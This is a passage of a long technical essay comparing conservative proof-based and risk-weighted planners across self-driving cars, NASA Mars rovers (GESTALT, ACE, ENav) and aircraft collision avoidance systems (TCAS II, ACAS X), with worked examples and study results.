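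Benciolini, Fink and colleagues (2024) divide the work in a similar way. Their planner uses probabilities to drive efficiently as long as it can still avoid causing a collision when others behave as predicted. If someone behaves unexpectedly and the planner can't guarantee this, it chooses the path with the lowest probability of a collision.

### Contingency planning

Some planners for road vehicles are conservative partly because they must choose one path before they know what will happen. A contingency planner instead prepares several paths and commits only to the part they share. In their review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a driver who gets ready to brake near a hidden crosswalk in case a pedestrian steps out.

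Suppose a car travels at 15 m/s towards a crosswalk 100 m ahead, and a parked lorry hides the crosswalk until the car is 20 m away. The car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and can brake at 6 m/s². If the planner assumes the crosswalk is empty, the car keeps its speed and needs 26.3 m to stop. If a pedestrian is there, the car reaches the crosswalk at nearly 9 m/s. If the planner must choose one fixed path that is safe whether or not a pedestrian is there, the car stops at the crosswalk every time.

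A contingency planner slows to 12.7 m/s before the crosswalk comes into view. From that speed it can stop within 20 m, so it brakes if it sees a pedestrian and speeds up again if it doesn't. If the car slows and accelerates at a gentle 2 m/s², the precaution adds about 0.2 seconds to the trip when the crosswalk is empty, compared with 7.5 seconds for a complete stop.

In the form that Zheng and colleagues describe, the planner solves

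minimize the total cost of all branches

subject to: each branch is safe in its own scenario, and branches share the same actions until the car can tell their scenarios apart

The second condition prevents the planner from braking only in the pedestrian branch before it could have seen the pedestrian. The planner can also require each branch to end in a state from which a fallback works indefinitely, so that the car stays safe after the plan ends. The resulting plan is proved safe for every listed scenario. Probabilities can still affect performance if the planner gives likely branches more weight in its objective function.

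The proof doesn't cover scenarios missing from the list. Long lists are also hard to handle, since ten independent yes-or-no events already produce 1,024 combinations. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers usually react to faults inside the car once they occur, and increasingly use branching plans for other drivers' behaviour. For unfamiliar situations that don't fit the model at all, they rely mostly on testing.

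A car can also act to find out sooner which branch it is in, for instance by edging forward to see whether another driver gives way. The planner in *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) decides how much to probe by predicting how much its actions will reveal about the other driver. It also adjusts its limit on conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, to its confidence. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) criticizes the more common practice of giving a safety filter the same conservative limits regardless of how reliable the planner's decisions are.

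### Driverless cars in service

Li and colleagues write that companies testing driverless cars usually make them drive conservatively to avoid errors. The cars travel more slowly and leave longer gaps than the traffic around them, so they become moving bottlenecks that cause congestion and can endanger other drivers.

A low crash rate in service is good evidence about a whole fleet, but establishing a low rate of the worst crashes takes a very long time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles an hour, a fleet would have to drive about 90 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. To show that its rate is 1,000 times lower, it would have to drive 90 billion. Minor crashes are more frequent, so a fleet can establish their rate much sooner,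 but a planner that avoids minor crashes doesn't necessarily avoid fatal ones equally well.

Like the cart's test stops, miles driven are evidence of safety only if the planner and the conditions stay the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a fleet can build a good record on empty roads. They also question counting how often a safety driver has to take over, because near-accidents may not predict the rarest and most difficult accidents.

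Crashes in which a human driver hits a driverless car from behind are especially hard to interpret. Under RSS the rear driver is usually responsible, but a planner that brakes for every hazard it can't rule out gives the drivers behind it more chances to hit it. Excluding these collisions from the crash rate may therefore understate the risk of conservative planning, but including all of them attributes other people's tailgating to the planner.

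Stopping can also cause trouble without a crash. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at junctions where the traffic signals had gone dark. Waiting is a reasonable fallback for one car, but a power cut puts many cars in the same position at once, and together they can block a road that buses and fire engines need. Tests of a single car would be unlikely to reveal this problem.

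The stalled cars are not evidence against one method in particular, because either could produce such stops. A planner restricted to proved-safe actions would wait if it couldn't prove that crossing drivers would give way, and one with a risk limit would wait if it estimated that too many of them wouldn't.

A fleet's good record cannot be credited to either planning method, because a driverless taxi can combine predictions of what others will do, fixed safety rules and an emergency fallback. Its record also depends on its sensors, its remote staff and the streets where the company allows it to drive. To separate the effects of the two methods, a company would have to run the same cars on the same streets and change only the planner, as Liu and colleagues did in simulation.

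Even that comparison depends on what happens after a stop. Liu and colleagues counted every stop on their simulated highway as safe, but a car standing in a motorway lane is an obstacle. A driver who approaches at 30 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. The share of runs with a stop was 20.1 percentage points higher for REFINE, the worst-case planner, than for RADIUS, which accepted some risk. The share with a crash was 0.8 points higher for RADIUS. If about 1 in 25 stops led to a collision, REFINE would have had as many crashes as RADIUS and would still have completed fewer journeys.

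## Mars rovers before and after a tighter safety check

A rover that stops on Mars blocks no traffic, and almost nothing around it moves. It only loses time while it waits for engineers on Earth to send a new plan. A collision, however, can end the mission, because nobody can go there to make repairs. When NASA's rovers choose their own route, they are therefore allowed to take only paths that have passed a safety check.

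NASA has used two such checks. Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity, which landed between 2004 and 2012, carried a planner called GESTALT. Perseverance, which landed in 2021, carries a less conservative check called Approximate Clearance Evaluation, or ACE.

### How GESTALT treats a rock

In *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) explain that GESTALT represents the rover as a single point. GESTALT in effect enlarges each hazard by the rover's radius and keeps the point outside the enlarged area, so that every part of the rover stays away from the hazard.

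Suppose a rover has a radius of 1.5 m, and hazardous rocks 40 cm across lie scattered at random, ten to every 100 m². The rocks cover only about 1% of the ground. Enlarging each rock by the rover's radius turns it into a blocked disc 3.4 m across, and together these discs rule out about 60% of the rover's possible positions. Many of those positions are harmless. For example, the rover could straddle a rock that would pass well below its belly.

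GESTALT is also too strict on smooth ground. It fits flat planes to the terrain, so it overestimates the clearance under the rover wherever the ground curves. Engineers compensated with heavy penalties for roughness and steps, tuned to keep the rover safe on the worst ground. The same penalties apply on nearly flat ground, where rovers do most of their driving.

### The four steps of ACE

Perseverance has six wheels, three on each side, joined by a suspension of hinged arms. Working out exactly how the rover will settle on rough ground takes repeated calculation, which is too slow for its processor. ACE calculates the worst posture the rover could end up in instead. For each position and heading along a path, it goes through four steps:

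1. It draws a rectangle on the ground for each wheel, large enough to contain every spot where that wheel could stand, whatever the rover's tilt and suspension angles.
2. It finds the lowest and highest ground in each rectangle.
3. It puts these heights through the equations of the suspension, which gives a range for the tilt, the suspension angles and the height of the belly.
4. It compares the worst value in each range with a safety limit. It also rejects the position if the ground within any one rectangle varies too much in height.

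The third step is fast because the suspension angles rise or fall steadily with the height of each wheel, so ACE needs to try only the extreme heights. The sideways tilt, for example, follows from the heights of two joints, one on each side of the rover:

sin(tilt) = (height of right joint − height of left joint) / distance between them

Suppose the joints are 2 m apart, and the ground could raise the right joint by up to 20 cm and the left by up to 10 cm. The tilt could then be anywhere from 2.9° one way to 5.7° the other. With a limit of 5°, ACE would reject the position, even if the rover would actually settle at 1°.

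On perfectly flat ground, the range shrinks to a single exact value. On rough ground, ACE can still be very cautious. In one simulated drive, it allowed for a pitch of about 10° when the true figure was about 1°. Such overestimates typically happen when a large rock lies inside a wheel's rectangle but the wheel misses it. Some of the extreme combinations are also impossible because they place the same wheel at its highest and lowest positions at once.

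### Three safety checks on the same 80 maps

Otsu and colleagues compared ACE with two other checks in simulation. One was a version of GESTALT that they wrote for the test, since they could not easily use the flight software. The other was an ideal check that calculated exactly how the rover would settle. They ran all three with the same path search, so only the check differed.

The rover had to reach a point 20 m away on flat ground strewn with rocks. The tests used 20 maps for each of four rock densities (the share of the ground covered by rocks). The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal, then the average extra distance compared with a straight line.

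| Ground covered by rocks | GESTALT-like check | ACE | Ideal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40%, 33% extra | at least 95%, almost none | 100%, almost none |
| 15% | 0% | at least 95%, 12% extra | 100%, almost none |
| 20% | 0% | far fewer, 33% extra | 100%, 3% extra |

This experiment isolates the performance lost by rejecting safe actions that can't be proved safe, like the 3 minutes the van lost because nobody could show that route D was safe. All three planners rejected every dangerous path and differed only in how many safe paths they also rejected. With rocks on 20% of the ground, ACE increased the driving distance by 30 percentage points more than the ideal check did.

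The other part of the loss, which came from avoiding real danger, was tiny. The ideal planner's paths were within 3% of a straight line, the shortest path possible, so accepting some risk of collision would have saved almost no distance on these maps. A better safety check could therefore recover nearly all of the GESTALT-like planner's loss.

Each row covers only 20 maps, so one run changes a success rate by 5 points. The gap between 40% and 95% is still far too large to be chance. The figures for extra distance are less certain because they appear to leave out failed runs. If so, the GESTALT-like planner's 33% comes from only the eight maps it crossed, which were probably the easier ones.

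The improvement mattered for the mission because Perseverance's landing site, Jezero Crater, is rockier than any earlier rover's, with rocks covering up to 15–20% of the ground in places. Otsu and colleagues expected the rover to find a way around patches with more than 15% cover.

### Camera error and a 15 mm margin

In simulations with a perfect map of the ground, the rover's true posture always stayed within ACE's bounds. A real rover has to measure the ground with a pair of cameras. Otsu and colleagues drove a test rover called Athena for 130 m over sand and bedrock on a slope at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and compared its posture with ACE's bounds. In 1.26% of samples, at least one measurement fell outside the bounds. The largest errors were 3.2° in pitch and 12 mm in clearance.

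To restore the guarantee, they widened the range of heights for each wheel by a margin at both ends. Violations fell to 0.30% of samples with a 5 mm margin, 0.05% with 10 mm, and zero with 15 mm. The 15 mm margin makes the check more conservative, because it treats every rock as 15 mm taller and every hole as 15 mm deeper.

A violation does not by itself mean a collision, because the rover is usually well inside its safety limits. But the proof holds only if the camera error never exceeds the margin. A 130 m drive is weak evidence that it never does, because that is only about 0.3% of the distance Perseverance has since covered.

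The team also spent 42 days testing ACE on a larger rover, on slopes of up to 30° and with rocks covering 15% of the ground. The rover reliably avoided obstacles without hitting its belly on them. Otsu and colleagues treat these results as mostly qualitative because the software and the test ground kept changing and each run took 20 to 30 minutes.

### Self-driving on Mars

By October 2024, Perseverance had driven about 90% of its distance autonomously, compared with about 6% for Curiosity, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). The 90% includes some driving in which the rover did not choose its own path. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, breaks down the first 30 km of driving.

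| Driving mode | What the rover did | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Full avoidance | Steered round hazards by itself | 75.08% |
| Guarded | Followed a set path and stopped at any hazard | 0.61% |
| Unguarded, with mapping | Followed a set path and mapped the ground, but did not use the map to judge safety | 15.31% |
| Total counted as autonomous | | 91.00% |

The share of distance driven in full avoidance mode has hardly changed since. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 75.28% of 42.3 km by December 2025. That is probably the fairer figure to compare with Curiosity's 6%, because Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues report in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that earlier rovers used autonomous navigation for less than 7% of their driving.

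Much besides ACE changed between the two rovers, so the jump from 6% to 75% doesn't measure ACE's effect. Curiosity had to stop for about two minutes at each step to process images and plan. Perseverance has a second computer with a special chip for images, and it can usually plan the next stretch while driving. Autonomous driving slowed earlier rovers by a factor of four to ten. Perseverance averages 92 m an hour in full avoidance mode, slightly more than when it follows a path sent from Earth, so its operators have little reason not to use that mode.

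Curiosity's operators also had other reasons to avoid it, including damage to the rover's wheels and the priorities of its scientists, according to Rankin and colleagues. Perseverance's mission, by contrast, includes long drives between sampling sites. In spring 2022 the rover covered 5 km in 31 Martian days, or sols, more than three times Curiosity's best over the same number of sols, but the team had cut back scientific work to leave more time for driving.

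Some evidence from Mars suggests that the tighter check helped too. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) notes that earlier rovers could not steer round closely spaced obstacles, which is consistent with how GESTALT enlarges obstacles. According to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*, Perseverance crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time that other rovers would have needed. Faster computers would also account for part of that gain.

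### Rough ground and loose sand

On sol 1096, Perseverance entered the most difficult terrain it had yet met. Even with ACE, its planner, Enhanced Autonomous Navigation (ENav), could not find a way through, which Verma and colleagues attribute to ENav's conservative settings. Engineers guided the rover by hand for two months until it reached an old river valley, where it could drive itself again.

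Those two months show how much a demand for proof can slow a rover. We can't tell how much of the delay came from safe paths that ENav failed to recognize, and how much from the engineers' willingness to accept risks that ENav ruled out. The rover came through undamaged, but that doesn't settle the question.

ACE also checks only the shape of the ground that the cameras can see. After more than 20 km of driving, Perseverance's steering stalled twice when its wheels pushed against mostly buried rocks. Sand is a more common problem. In late 2024 the rover climbed a hill that had looked easy from its slope and appearance, but the surface was so loose that the wheels kept slipping and several drives ended early. At another site the slip exceeded 94%, so the rover moved less than 6 cm for every metre its wheels turned, and the team gave up on reaching the rocks there.

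Engineers handle such risks with rules and judgement. They mark suspected sand traps as forbidden areas before a drive, and they set a limit on slip, which they raised for the climb. The rover normally measures how far it has moved by comparing successive images, but on one stretch the ground was too featureless for this to work. Maimone and colleagues describe how the team relaxed the check and required a successful measurement only once every 20 m. According to the design specification, the rover could still free itself after its wheels had turned through 20 m without moving it forward. The ground was also firm, so the rover was unlikely to dig itself in.

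A learned estimate of slip could make these decisions less dependent on human judgement. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, trained a neural network on 45 km of Perseverance's driving to predict slip from images. It estimates a low, a middle and a high value for each point, and scores the point by

max(middle value, high value − low value)

so ground counts as hazardous if the network expects slip or is unsure. ENav adds the score to the cost of a path, rules out ground above a maximum score, and still runs ACE afterwards. The result combines risk weighting for slip with a worst-case check for rocks.

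The network found about 70% of the hazardous points on drives that were not in its training data, and about one in six of the points it flagged was safe. It can therefore add to the existing precautions but not replace them. Chiu and colleagues also ran the system on a full-size test rover on Earth, mostly on flat ground among large rocks. That test showed that the parts of the software worked together, but not whether the rover would avoid slippery ground.

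### Learning which paths to check first

A planner can also lose time when it is slow to find a proved-safe path. *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020) describes how ENav searches. ENav considers 1,694 paths, each made up of one of 14 turns on the spot followed by two 3 m curves, each chosen from 11 options. It ranks the paths by driving time and by the slope and roughness of the ground, then checks them in that order by running ACE every 25 cm along each path. The rover drives the first metre of the best path that passes, and ENav starts again.

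Each ACE check takes 10 to 20 milliseconds on the rover's processor. Evaluating every path would require more than 22,000 checks and take over three minutes. If the best-ranked paths all fail, the rover may have to stop while it checks lower-ranked ones.

Abcouwer and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where ACE would reject a position, and used the predictions in the ranking. ACE remained the final check, so a wrong prediction could waste time but not let a dangerous path through. *MLNav* (Daftry, Abcouwer and colleagues, 2022) extended this work. The table gives its results for simulated terrain with slopes above 15° or rocks on more than 7% of the ground. A planning cycle counts as slow if it needs more than 275 checks.

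| Planner | Reached the goal | Extra distance | ACE checks per cycle | Slow cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENav | 69.9% | 25.4% | 377 | 20% |
| ENav, stops at the first safe path | 69.0% | 22.1% | 216 | 19% |
| Learned ranking | 72.5% | 20.4% | 283 | 7.1% |
| Learned ranking, stops at the first safe path | 69.3% | 19.5% | 90 | 6.5% |
| The same, with a more varied set of paths | 78.8% | 17.6% | 317 | 12.6% |

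No run failed because the rover broke a safety limit. The failures came from running out of time or finding no path.

Learned ranking alone barely changed how often the rover reached its goal, but it freed enough computing time to search a better, more varied set of paths. Together, the learned ranking and the new paths raised the success rate by 9 points without weakening the safety check. Daftry and colleagues did not test the new paths with ENav's ordinary ranking, so part of the gain may come from the paths rather than the learned ranking.

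The network also shortened the routes. Abcouwer and colleagues suggest that ACE tends to approve narrow gaps that close once the rover slips, forcing the rover to turn back. The network's smoother estimates steer the rover away from such places. A planner restricted to proved-safe paths can therefore still benefit from a rough estimate of risk when choosing among them.

Daftry and colleagues also rebuilt the terrain of two real drives on Mars. The number of checks per cycle fell from 284 to 43 on one and from 271 to 28 on the other, while the paths stayed much the same. Only part of this reduction came from the network, because the new planner stopped at the first safe path, whereas ENav normally keeps checking until it reaches a quota of 275. On easy simulated terrain, stopping early cut checks from 275 to 74 without any learning, and the network reduced them further to 39.

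The savings also don't include the time needed to run the network. Running it took 125 milliseconds on a modern graphics processor, which Perseverance doesn't have.

In December 2025, engineers on Earth divided the work in a similar way. A generative AI model chose waypoints for two of Perseverance's drives, of 210 and 246 m. Before sending the commands, NASA ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

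### Estimating the risk instead

ACE's bound on sideways tilt assumes that all three wheels on one side stand at their highest and all three on the other at their lowest. If each wheel independently had a 5% chance of standing at its assumed extreme, all six would do so about once in 64 million times. The wheels are not independent, since those on one side tend to roll over the same rocks, but the bound still covers many postures that hardly ever occur.

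Ghosh, Otsu and Ono (2018) proposed a probabilistic version of ACE in *Probabilistic Kinematic State Estimation for Motion Planning of Planetary Rovers*. Otsu and colleagues mention it as a way to reduce false alarms on rough ground. It would let a planner accept a position whose worst case is dangerous but very unlikely. But the planner would need trustworthy probabilities for the ground height under each wheel, and these would have to account for the rare large camera errors that a fixed margin is meant to cover.

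Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka (2026), in *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments*, go further by making risk part of the objective. Their planner simulates each candidate movement under a range of errors in its model of how the rover moves, then penalizes the conditional value at risk, which is the average result in the worst cases. A second stage smooths the chosen path and reduces the risk further, but it can't move the path to the other side of an obstacle.

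In the main simulation, a planner that ignored risk in the first stage went straight between two obstacles whose positions were very uncertain. Its collision risk score was 0.94, and smoothing reduced it to 0.29. With the risk penalty in the first stage, the planner chose a route past obstacles with better-known positions, and the final score was 0.006. The control effort was almost the same, at 18.4 units compared with 18.6. As in the maze with two new obstacles, safety barely reduced performance because a good alternative route existed.

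The scores are not real probabilities of a collision. The planner gives each point on the path a risk of

exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance to an obstacle and σ is a measure of uncertainty that the user chooses. It then combines the points as if they were independent. Ten points at a distance of 2σ give a total of 77%, and twenty points along the same stretch give 95%, although the path is no more dangerous. The scores can rank paths that have the same number of points, but they can't show that a path meets a limit such as 1 in 1,000.

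Kelkar and colleagues also drove a small rover along the planned paths on loose ground, where it stayed within about 6 cm of its path on average. The rover got its position from an external motion-capture system, which no rover on Mars can rely on. Kelkar and colleagues did not compare their planner with ACE. Running both on maps like the 80 that Otsu and colleagues used would show how much of ACE's extra distance a risk estimate can avoid and how many collisions it allows.

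## Aircraft collision avoidance by rules, by weighted costs and by proof

An airliner can't stop in the air while a computer searches for a safe path, as a rover can on the ground. When two aircraft are less than about a minute from a collision, an onboard computer can issue an advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. A missing advisory can lead to deaths, while an unnecessary one distracts the pilots and may take the aircraft off the altitude that air traffic control assigned.

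*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main systems. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II (TCAS II), which airlines have used widely since the mid-1990s, follows fixed rules. Its intended successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), weighs the risk of a collision against the disturbance to the pilots.

Mid-air collisions are too rare for accident statistics to show which system is better. Jet airliners have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, and they fly just over 75 million hours a year. Showing with 95% confidence that a new system does no worse would take about 26 years without a collision. Researchers therefore simulate encounters and count near collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. Katz and colleagues put the chance that a near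 collision is an actual collision below 10%.

### Fixed rules in TCAS II

TCAS II predicts the paths of both aircraft by assuming that each will keep flying straight at its current speed. It alerts the pilots if the time until the aircraft pass and the predicted distance between them are both below set thresholds. When the pilots need to act, it selects the direction of the maneuver first and then its strength.

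Suppose both aircraft are flying level, the other one is 100 ft higher, and they will pass in 25 seconds. TCAS assumes that the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond and then accelerates steadily to the advised vertical speed. With a vertical speed v, an acceleration a and t seconds left after the response begins, the aircraft changes altitude by

vt − v²/(2a)

An aircraft that accelerates at a quarter of gravity (8 ft/s²) to a vertical speed of 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) moves 461 ft up or down in the remaining 20 seconds. Climbing would put it 361 ft above the other aircraft and descending would put it 561 ft below, so TCAS selects a descent. It then selects the mildest advisory that gives the required separation, say 400 ft. "Do not climb" would leave only 100 ft, so TCAS advises a descent at 1,500 ft/min.

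Each of these predictions covers one possible future, while a reachable set covers everything the other aircraft might do. Designers added many more rules to handle poor sensor data and to decide when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory, but these rules are not proofs. Comparing TCAS II with ACAS X therefore tests fixed rules against weighted costs, and shows little about the effect of restricting a planner to proved-safe actions.

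The rules still prevent most collisions. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier simulations suggest that TCAS reduces the collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow the advisories. Its main weaknesses are that it alerts too often in crowded airspace and is hard to change, because a small adjustment to one rule can alter the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are difficult to predict.

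### Weighted costs in ACAS X

ACAS X replaces most of the rules with a table. In the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, a state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. For each state s and each possible advisory a, the table holds the expected total cost

Q(s, a) = cost(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

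where the sum covers every possible next state s′. The computation, called dynamic programming, starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability also works backwards, but it assumes the worst disturbance at every step, while ACAS X averages over random accelerations of the other aircraft and random delays in the pilot's response.

In flight, the system looks up the advisory with the lowest expected cost, which may be no advisory at all. Its sensors are imperfect, so it averages the costs over a set of possible states, weighting each state by its probability.

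A near collision has a very high cost. Issuing an advisory has a much lower one, as do strengthening an advisory and reversing it from a climb to a descent or the other way round. Suppose an alert costs 1 unit, and the system can alert now or wait five seconds. In nine cases out of ten, the other aircraft will level off in that time and no alert will be necessary. In the tenth, a late alert leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a near collision, so waiting carries an overall risk of 1 in 10,000. Alerting now reduces that to 1 in 100,000. If a near collision costs C units, the expected costs are

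alert now: 1 + C/100,000

wait: 0.1 + C/10,000

Waiting has the lower cost as long as C, the cost of a near collision, is below 10,000 units. Suppose that 1 in 20 early alerts points the wrong way and that a reversal costs 20 units. This adds 1 unit to the cost of alerting now, so the system waits unless C is more than about 21,000 units.

The real table has the same tendency. Katz and colleagues show that when the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the best choice can be to wait until it is clear which will end up higher. The table's output can also be "no alert" just before a collision that neither a climb nor a descent could still prevent, because an alert would then incur a penalty and bring no benefit.

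Some of the costs in ACAS X act as strict rules. If both aircraft have a collision avoidance system, one system chooses its advisory first and sends the other a restriction, such as not to climb. ACAS X enforces that restriction by adding a very large cost to every climbing advisory.

### The Lincoln Laboratory comparison

Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) compared the two systems in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, while developing ACAS X at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. To measure safety, they ran both systems through the same millions of simulated encounters, with the same sensor noise and standard pilot response. They generated these encounters from a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. To count alerts, they replayed more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around 21 busy terminal areas.

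The ACAS X team went through nine versions of the system in fifteen months, mostly by changing the costs. The first version reversed its advisories nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it issued ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of a second one infinite.

The first three versions also issued more climb and descend advisories than TCAS, although they alerted less often overall. These advisories are the most disruptive because the aircraft has to change altitude. The team raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised and current vertical speeds. Later versions replaced many climb and descend advisories with milder ones, such as levelling off.

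The main safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the number of near collisions with the system divided by the number without it.

| Measure | Final version of ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 1.48%, down from 3.60% |
| Disruptive alerts | 28% fewer |
| All alerts | 59% fewer in the abstract, 50% fewer in the results section |
| Reversals | 68% fewer in the text, 65% fewer in the summary table |
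| Advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% fewer |
| Advisories strengthened later | 6% more |

The last row reflects a difference in how the two systems use alerts. ACAS X starts with the mildest advisory predicted to work and strengthens it if necessary. TCAS often starts with a climb or descent and then weakens it. In the recorded encounters, TCAS weakened advisories more than 9,200 times and ACAS X did so 14 times.

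Fewer alerts can make flying safer, partly because an unnecessary manoeuvre can create a conflict. Near collisions that would not have happened without TCAS made up 1.62 percentage points of its 3.60% risk ratio. ACAS X halved that figure to 0.81 points.

Fewer alerts may also make pilots more likely to follow the ones they get. More than 80% of TCAS alerts in the recordings came during normal operations, and about half came from aircraft passing 500 ft apart vertically under visual flight rules. A pilot who gets many such alerts has reason to doubt the next one. The simulations used the same standard pilot response for both systems, so the fall in the risk ratio doesn't include any gain from greater trust.

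For any one table, raising the cost per alert eventually increases the risk. ACAS X could reduce both alerts and risk compared with TCAS because TCAS was not using its alerts as effectively as possible. The size of the improvement is less certain because Holland and colleagues tuned ACAS X on the same kinds of encounters they used to judge it. The recordings also came from a programme that monitors TCAS alerts, so they probably left out encounters in which only ACAS X would have alerted.

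Stroeve (2023) reports in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* that a later European validation study found a smaller gain in safety. The safety benefit of ACAS Xa over TCAS was 16 to 24% if all pilots follow their advisories and 47% if one pilot does not. Alerts fell by about 60%.

### Checking the table against a proof

A low expected cost doesn't prove that a particular advisory is safe. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the developers to find out which advisories in the table they could prove safe.

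For each advisory, they first derived a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following that advisory can't lead to a near collision. For example, for an advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, the slowest response allowed follows a curve as the aircraft accelerates and then a straight line. The pilot can't climb more slowly than this, so every permitted path lies on or above it. A near collision can't happen if the other aircraft always stays far enough below that slowest path or to the side of it. The team verified this reasoning with theorem-proving software.

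They then compared the table with the safe regions at all 648,591,384,375 of the table's grid points. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advisory was not provably safe but another advisory was.

| Pilot's response | Counterexamples | All other points |
|---|---|---|
| After 3 seconds | 15.2 billion (2.3%) | 633.4 billion (97.7%) |
| Immediate | 15.6 billion (2.4%) | 633.0 billion (97.6%) |

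The 97.7% in the last column also includes points from which no advisory was provably safe, for example because the aircraft were already too close, so it is not the share of the table that is proved safe.

In one counterexample, an aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 3,000 ft/min. The other aircraft is 1,200 ft higher, descending at the same rate, and 22 seconds away. If neither pilot does anything, the aircraft cross in altitude well before they meet and pass about 1,000 ft apart vertically. But the table advises the first pilot not to climb. That aircraft levels off 155 ft above its starting altitude, and the other descends to within about 66 ft of that level as they pass.

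The developers traced this behaviour mainly to an inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and began improving that part of the system. They also used counterexamples to build stress tests.

The proof assumes that ACAS X has exact values for all positions and speeds, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, and that the pilot's own aircraft does not turn. It also assumes that the pilot responds within a set delay and with at least a set acceleration. The comparison covered only the grid points, although ACAS X interpolates between them in flight, and it left out the costs that the system adds during flight, such as those for flying near the ground.

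The test was too strict in requiring each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever, because ACAS X can revise its advice every second. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore also accepted an advisory if a later one could still prevent a near collision. They tried 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration.

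| Requirement | Counterexamples | No advisory provably safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed for ever | 14.8–15.5 billion | 10.4–13.5 billion |
| Safe with a later correction | 32–899 million | 11.0–14.2 billion |

The first row covers only the states in which no advisory was already in force, about 196 billion. Subtracting both kinds of failure leaves roughly 170 billion, or about 86%, in which the table's choice was provably safe under the assumptions.

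The second row shows that most of the original counterexamples were probably harmless delays. ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory, or none, because the conflict may resolve itself. A planner restricted to proved-safe actions could also wait if it could prove that a later advisory would still work.

The remaining counterexamples are more serious. In one, both aircraft are descending, and the other aircraft is 300 ft higher and descending faster. ACAS X advises the pilot to maintain the descent. By the time a second advisory could take effect, even the fastest descent ACAS X can advise is too slow to get clear. An early advisory to climb would have worked.

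Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers of ACAS X three ways to add the safe regions to the system. The first is to give unproved advisories a prohibitive cost when computing the table. The second is to check the table's choice in flight and replace it if it fails the check, which would amount to a safety filter. The third is to add the prohibitive cost in flight. An infinite cost would prevent the planner from choosing an unproved advisory while a proved one was available, but a finite cost would still allow that choice when the proved advisory was disruptive enough.

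### Proofs that allow the other aircraft to manoeuvre

Assuming that the other aircraft flies straight leaves out many dangerous encounters. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, replaced this assumption with a game in which the other pilot may accelerate up or down at any moment, within a limit. They proved that a pilot who receives a safe advisory can always avoid a near collision, provided their own aircraft is more manoeuvrable than the other.

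To reach the advised vertical speed in time, the pilot must accelerate at

a + c

where a is the acceleration that would be enough if the other aircraft flew straight. If a is a quarter of gravity and the other aircraft can accelerate at an eighth, the pilot needs three eighths. That is a lot to ask, since pilots in a set of recorded European flights mostly accelerated more gently than the standard quarter of gravity, according to Stroeve.

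The proofs cover vertical manoeuvres even when ACAS X issues a series of advisories. For horizontal manoeuvres they cover only a single advisory that the pilot continues to follow.

### Pilots and sensors that vary

Real pilots also don't always follow advisories. Stroeve cites a survey of 3,800 pilots that suggests they don't follow about 11% of advisories. In US radar data, pilots followed only 62% of climb and descend advisories.

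To measure the effect, Stroeve simulated sets of 50,000 encounters between two aircraft that both had TCAS or both had a development version of ACAS Xa. Every encounter would have ended in a near collision without either system, and he ran each one 20 times with random sensor errors. The table gives the number of near collisions that remained per 10,000 runs.

| Pilots | Turns only: TCAS | Turns only: ACAS Xa | Turns and vertical changes: TCAS | Turns and vertical changes: ACAS Xa |
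|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both respond in the standard way | 21 | 0.5 | 39 | 34 |
| Both respond, with varying delay and strength | 23 | 3 | 46 | 49 |
| Each has a 10% chance of ignoring the first advisory, but may follow a later one | 39 | 31 | 76 | 95 |
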